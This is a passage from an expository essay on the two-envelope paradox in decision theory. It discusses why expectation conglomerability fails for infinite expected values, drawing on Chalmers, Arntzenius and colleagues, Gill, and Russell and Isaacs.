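Meacham and Weisberg's position on the open version is therefore much stronger. They think you can consistently swap after you look while denying that swapping helps before you look. These views would conflict only if preferring to switch given every possible amount implied preferring to switch overall, a principle they reject because of Chalmers's argument in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*.

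## Why a gain at every amount does not justify switching before you look

If you would prefer to switch whatever amount you found, it seems to follow that you should prefer to switch without looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle behind this step expectation conglomerability. It concerns a partition, which is a list of cases of which exactly one must hold. If option Y has a higher expected value than option X given every case O_i on the list, then Y has the higher expected value overall:

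if E(Y|O_i) > E(X|O_i) for every i, then E(Y) > E(X).

In the envelope puzzle, the cases are the amounts you might hold. On Broome's distribution, E(B|A=x) is greater than x for every x. In the switching argument, the inference from this to E(B) > E(A) depends entirely on expectation conglomerability.

### Why the principle fails

The principle is safe when the expected values are finite. To calculate E(A), you multiply each possible amount x by its probability and add up the results. To calculate E(B) from the same list, you replace each x with E(B|A=x). If every replacement is an increase, the total must increase too. On Broome's distribution, the two calculations begin like this:

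E(A) = 1/6 + 5/9 + 20/27 + …

E(B) = 1/3 + 11/18 + 22/27 + …

Every term in the second series is larger than the one above it, but both series grow without limit, so both totals are infinite and neither is greater. According to the same encyclopedia entry, one total cannot be a larger infinity than the other, because a sum of finite numbers like this can only be +∞. The apparent advantage of B also depends on how you calculate E(B). If you list the possible values of B with their own probabilities, you get 1/6 + 5/9 + 20/27 + … again, because the two envelopes have the same distribution.

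In *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) rejected the principle for this reason. They rejected it even when the better option has a finite expected value in every case, as it does on Broome's distribution. They also pointed out that for every possible gain there is an equally probable loss of the same size.

*Two Envelope Paradox Solution*, an essay on a personal website, criticizes Arntzenius and McCarthy for never explaining why the principle is false. Speaks (2008) suggests an answer in a course handout, *The two-envelope paradox*. The principle implies that you should switch if you imagine learning the amount in your own envelope, but stick if you imagine learning the amount in the other one. It therefore implies both that E(B) is greater than E(A) and that E(A) is greater than E(B), so it cannot be valid for every partition.

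This can happen only if the partition is infinite. With finitely many cases and a finite expected value in each, the totals are finite and the principle holds. Infinite expected values, however, are not essential if we relax the usual rules of probability. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, consider a fair lottery over all the positive whole numbers, in which each number has the same infinitesimal probability. They group the numbers into {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, with one odd number and two even ones in each set. The probability of an odd number is 1/2 overall but 1/3 given any of the sets. A ticket that pays 1 for an odd number is therefore worth 0.50 beforehand but only 1/3 given any set, so a certain 0.40 is worse than the ticket beforehand but better given every set. An option can thus be better on average in every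 case of an infinite partition and still be worse overall, even when the largest prize is 1.

### Two separate St. Petersburg games

Chalmers made the failure easier to see by changing how the host fills the envelopes. In *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, the host plays a separate St. Petersburg game for each envelope and puts the winnings inside, so neither amount need be half or double the other. Whatever you find in A is finite, while B still has an infinite expected value because its game was independent. You would therefore want to switch after finding any amount. But before you look, you know the same things about both envelopes, so you have no reason to prefer B.

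If you find 1,024, the other envelope holds more only one time in 1,024 and less about 99.8 per cent of the time, but its expected value is still infinite. Chalmers observes that any actual result of such a game is disappointing compared with its expected value, so you will always want another turn once you know the result. This gives you no reason to want another turn before you know it.

Arntzenius and McCarthy had already described where this kind of disappointment can lead, in a story that Speaks quotes. In it, you are immortal and care equally about every day of your future. You value a day in Heaven at 1, a day in Purgatory at 0 and a day in Hell at −1. God lets you play a St. Petersburg game for days in Heaven. The next morning, God offers you another turn if you give up your winnings and spend that day in Hell. Your winnings are finite and the new game has an infinite expected value,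 so you accept. You get the same offer every morning and accept it each time, so you spend eternity in Hell.

Chalmers traces the failure of the principle to the kind of instability that Norton had shown for Broome's distribution. In the series for E(B − A), the positive and the negative terms both have infinite totals, so grouping them differently can make every term positive or every term negative. Chalmers therefore concludes that if the expected amount is finite, the original puzzle's premise that switching is favourable at every amount is false. If the expected amount is infinite, the premise may be true, but it does not follow that you should switch before looking.

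In Chalmers's game, E(B|A=x) is infinite, whereas on Broome's distribution it is finite because the other envelope cannot hold more than 2x. *Two Envelope Paradox Solution* objects that comparing a finite amount with an infinite expected value is therefore irrelevant to the original puzzle. Because of this difference, someone could accept Chalmers's example while still trusting the principle whenever the conditional expected values are finite. But Broome's distribution already refutes that narrower principle, because the symmetry of the envelopes contradicts its conclusion. The case against the principle therefore does not depend on Chalmers's game, which is just an easier illustration.

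Chalmers suggests that the principle may hold when all the expected values are finite and the series converge absolutely, leaving aside problems like Newcomb's. Weaker conditions might also be enough, and Chalmers leaves open what the weakest are.

Ackermans sees some merit in the suggestion that the principle breaks down when E(B − A) is undefined, reasoning that this happens if and only if switching is favourable at every amount. A gain at every amount does imply that E(B − A) is undefined, but the converse is false. Clark and Shackel discuss a distribution with 2p_0 = 1/2 and 2p_n = p_(n−1), which is the St. Petersburg borderline case with every amount halved. E(B − A) is undefined for this distribution, but switching gains you nothing on average if you hold 2 or more.

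E(B − A) can be undefined even when switching is usually a bad idea. If 2^n p_n = 1/(n + 1) for n ≥ 1, switching loses money on average at every amount from 4 up, but the expected gains and the expected losses each still add up to infinity. The paradox requires an undefined expected gain, but this example shows that an undefined expected gain is not sufficient.

### How this differs from ordinary dominance

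The simplest kind of dominance reasoning still works. Suppose someone offers you a choice between the first and second numbers of a pair, and the possible pairs are (1, 3), (10, 30), (100, 300) and so on. You should take the second number, because it is larger in every pair. *Two Envelope Paradox Solution* gives this example and points out that the reasoning holds even if both numbers have infinite averages.

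Ackermans calls this statewise dominance. It compares what you would receive in each possible state of the world, and switching envelopes does not pass that test. If you hold 4, there are two possible states: the other envelope holds 8, or it holds 2. Switching is better on average across the two, but worse in the second. The switching argument depends on what Ackermans calls the "Expectation Dominance Principle", the rule that you should choose an option if it has a positive expected gain in every case of a partition. You can reject that rule without giving up statewise dominance.

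Chalmers calls the principle that fails an unrestricted dominance principle, which makes the conclusion sound more radical than it is. *Two Envelope Paradox Solution* objects that restricting dominance so broadly would rule out sensible choices, such as taking the larger number in each pair. But Chalmers says only that the principle is not valid in general, and he accepts that it probably holds in some infinite cases; cases of statewise dominance are obvious candidates.

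### Knowing what you will prefer later

Someone could defend switching by appealing to your future preferences. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne formulate a Preference Reflection Principle, under which the value you give an option now should equal the value you expect it to have for you later. If you will look in your envelope after making a final choice, the gain you will then calculate from switching has an average of 7/12 on Clark and Shackel's main distribution and an infinite average on Broome's. In both cases the expected gain before you look, E(B − A), is undefined, so the present and future values do not match. Ackermans concludes that we must give up either the principle or distributions of this kind.

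Arntzenius and colleagues give up the principle that an expected gain from switching at every amount justifies switching before you look. They point out that when the distribution gives such a gain at every amount, you could control your later preference by choosing which amount to learn. If you learn the amount you hold, you will want to switch, and if you learn the other amount, you will want to stick. It would be odd to let your present choice depend on which envelope you expect to open, since opening it changes neither amount.

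They also describe how acting on the expected gains can lead to a certain loss. A buyer owns lottery ticket A, which will be worth a power of 2. The lottery officials offer to exchange it for ticket B for a fee of 0.01. If A is worth 1, B will be worth 2. Otherwise, B will be worth double A with probability 3/7 and half of A with probability 4/7. The expected gain exceeds the fee for every value of A, so the buyer accepts. The officials then offer, for another 0.01, to exchange B for a special ticket that has the same relation to B as B has to A. The buyer accepts again and gets ticket A back, having paid 0.02 in fees. The probabilities are those of the envelope game with p_n = 1/8 × (3/4)^n, another member of the family that Norton studied.

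Hájek's Avoid Certain Frustration Principle, which Sesardić (2018) quotes and criticises in *Avoid Certain Frustration*, is another way to base present choices on later preferences. Under the principle, you should not choose an option if you are certain that a rational future self will wish you had chosen the other, unless this is true of both options. Hájek's example is a bet on whether a cable installer will come in the morning or the afternoon. If you bet on the morning, part of it will pass before the installer arrives, and the afternoon will then look like the better bet. You can't be certain of similar frustration if you bet on the afternoon, even though the installer is equally likely to come in either half of the day.

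Ackermans argues that this principle leads directly to switching, because you are certain to wish you had switched once you see what A holds. But the principle does not apply when you are certain to regret either choice, as you are if you will open only the envelope you end up with. It supports switching only if you will see the amount in A whichever envelope you take, and it would support sticking if you were going to see the amount in B instead. This is still a good reason to doubt the principle. Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff also argue in *Avoiding certain frustration, reflection, and the cable guy paradox* (2008) that it is false and that rejecting it resolves the cable installer problem.

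### Putting a limit on the amounts

If the host has limited funds, switching before you look has an expected gain of zero, even when switching is favourable at every amount but the largest. Take Broome's distribution, rule out any M above 2^10, or 1,024, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Rescaling leaves the ratios between the probabilities unchanged, so the other envelope is still worth 10 per cent more than yours on average at every amount from 2 to 1,024, and twice as much if you hold 1. These amounts contribute about 2.99 to the expected gain from switching. But with probability 0.0029 you hold 2,048, now the largest possible amount, and lose 1,024 by switching, which cancels the 2.99 exactly.

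The same calculation with higher limits gives these approximate figures:

| Largest M | Chance that you hold the largest amount | Loss from switching it | Expected gain from all other amounts | E(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 1 in 342 | 1,024 | 2.99 | 34.4 |
| 2^20 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.05 million | 52.6 | 629 |
| 2^40 | 1 in 66 million | 1.1 trillion | 16,600 | 199,000 |

Mathematically, any limit on the amounts solves the problem. The premise that switching is favourable at every amount becomes false, E(B − A) is zero, and nobody needs to reject expectation conglomerability. But with a limit of 2^40, a player would probably play a million games without seeing the one amount at which switching is unfavourable. It then seems strange that always switching brings no advantage in those games.

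Gill discusses distributions like this, cut off so high that even a million draws would hardly ever reach the limit. Switching almost always looks favourable, but Gill calls the gain illusory because the average of even a huge number of draws is still far below the expected value. With a limit of 2^40, you hold less than 1 per cent of E(A) about 98.6 per cent of the time. Switching also can't produce a systematic profit over any number of games, because the envelopes are symmetric and you are as likely to gain a given sum as to lose it. The 10 per cent gain at each amount is a long-run average, and in a million games the largest amounts you see will have come up too few times for their average gains to settle near 10 per cent.

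Gill also proves what happens in a sequence of distributions as half and double become almost equally likely. Suppose the probability that you hold the smaller amount, given what you find, approaches 1/2, except at amounts whose total probability shrinks to zero. Then for any fixed fraction of E(M), however small, the probability that M is below that fraction of E(M) approaches 1.

Suppose M is equally likely to be any of the first N powers of 2, starting from 1. If N is 20, M has a 50 per cent chance of being less than 1 per cent of its expected value. That chance rises to 87 per cent if N is 100, and to 98.4 per cent if N is 1,000. Someone who knows almost nothing about the amounts, and so treats half and double as nearly equally likely, is therefore close to the infinite case, even though the expected value is still finite.

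Gill concludes that expected value is no guide to decisions in such situations, which is a stronger claim than the examples require. In the closed version, the expected gain calculated over all the amounts is zero, which is the right answer. In the open version, if you find 16, the other envelope can hold only 8 or 32, so no rare, enormous prize affects the calculation. Gill's results are better evidence against treating an expected value as a forecast of what you will receive, even over a very long series of games.

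### Ruling out infinite expected values

The alternative is to keep expectation conglomerability and reject the cases where it fails. Ackermans thinks it would probably be irrational, in realistic situations, to have beliefs that give the envelopes an infinite expected value. But if you knew that a host with unlimited funds was using a coin that lands tails two times in three, it would seem rational to base your probabilities on the coin. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that utility has an upper limit. Gill finds this "too cheap", because models in finance, climatology and geophysics use distributions with infinite expected values as good approximations to real ones.

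Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue more carefully in *Infinite Prospects*, objecting to certain preferences rather than to the probabilities. They defend a Countable Sure Thing Principle: if one option is at least as good as another given every case in a partition, and better given at least one, then it is better overall. The partition may be infinite, as long as each case has a positive probability. The principle rules out the preferences behind Chalmers's game, since those preferences would require each envelope to be better than the other. It even rules out indifference in the borderline case where each p_n is half the one before, because switching is then favourable at the lowest amount and neutral at all the others.

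They argue for the principle with a story about Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game and add 100. The trip to make the exchange costs only 50, so Lin goes, and then learns that the other ticket has paid 16. Lin's own ticket is worth more than 116, or any other finite sum, so Lin refuses the exchange and goes home 50 poorer. The same would have happened whatever the other ticket had paid, so Lin was certain to be better off staying at home.

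Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne would reply that each of Lin's decisions was rational when Lin made it. On their view, rational people can suffer avoidable losses if they cannot commit in advance. Russell and Isaacs object that the same defence would excuse people who violate the finite version of the principle. Most decision theorists accept that version, partly because violating it leads to losses like Lin's. This is a strong objection to treating infinite cases as an exception, but it does not show that the principle is true, since someone could instead conclude that the argument from avoidable losses was never good.

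If we accept the Countable Sure Thing Principle, the envelope paradox cannot arise. Russell and Isaacs show that the principle rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed starting point. The principle still allows some things to be infinitely better than others, but not utility that is proportional to money without limit. If the utility of money is bounded, the expected utility of each envelope is finite even on Broome's distribution. The overall expected gain in utility from switching is then zero, so the expected gain cannot be positive at every amount.

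If utility must be bounded, some apparently reasonable preferences become irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would prefer any nonzero chance of extra years of life to a certain dollar, provided the number of years was large enough for that chance. This seems coherent, but it requires unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs also quote Vann McGee's objection that if utility is bounded, there must be some future date such that you should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a chocolate bar today. They find Methuselah's preferences reasonable and the chocolate bar trade strange, and admit they are not sure what to think.
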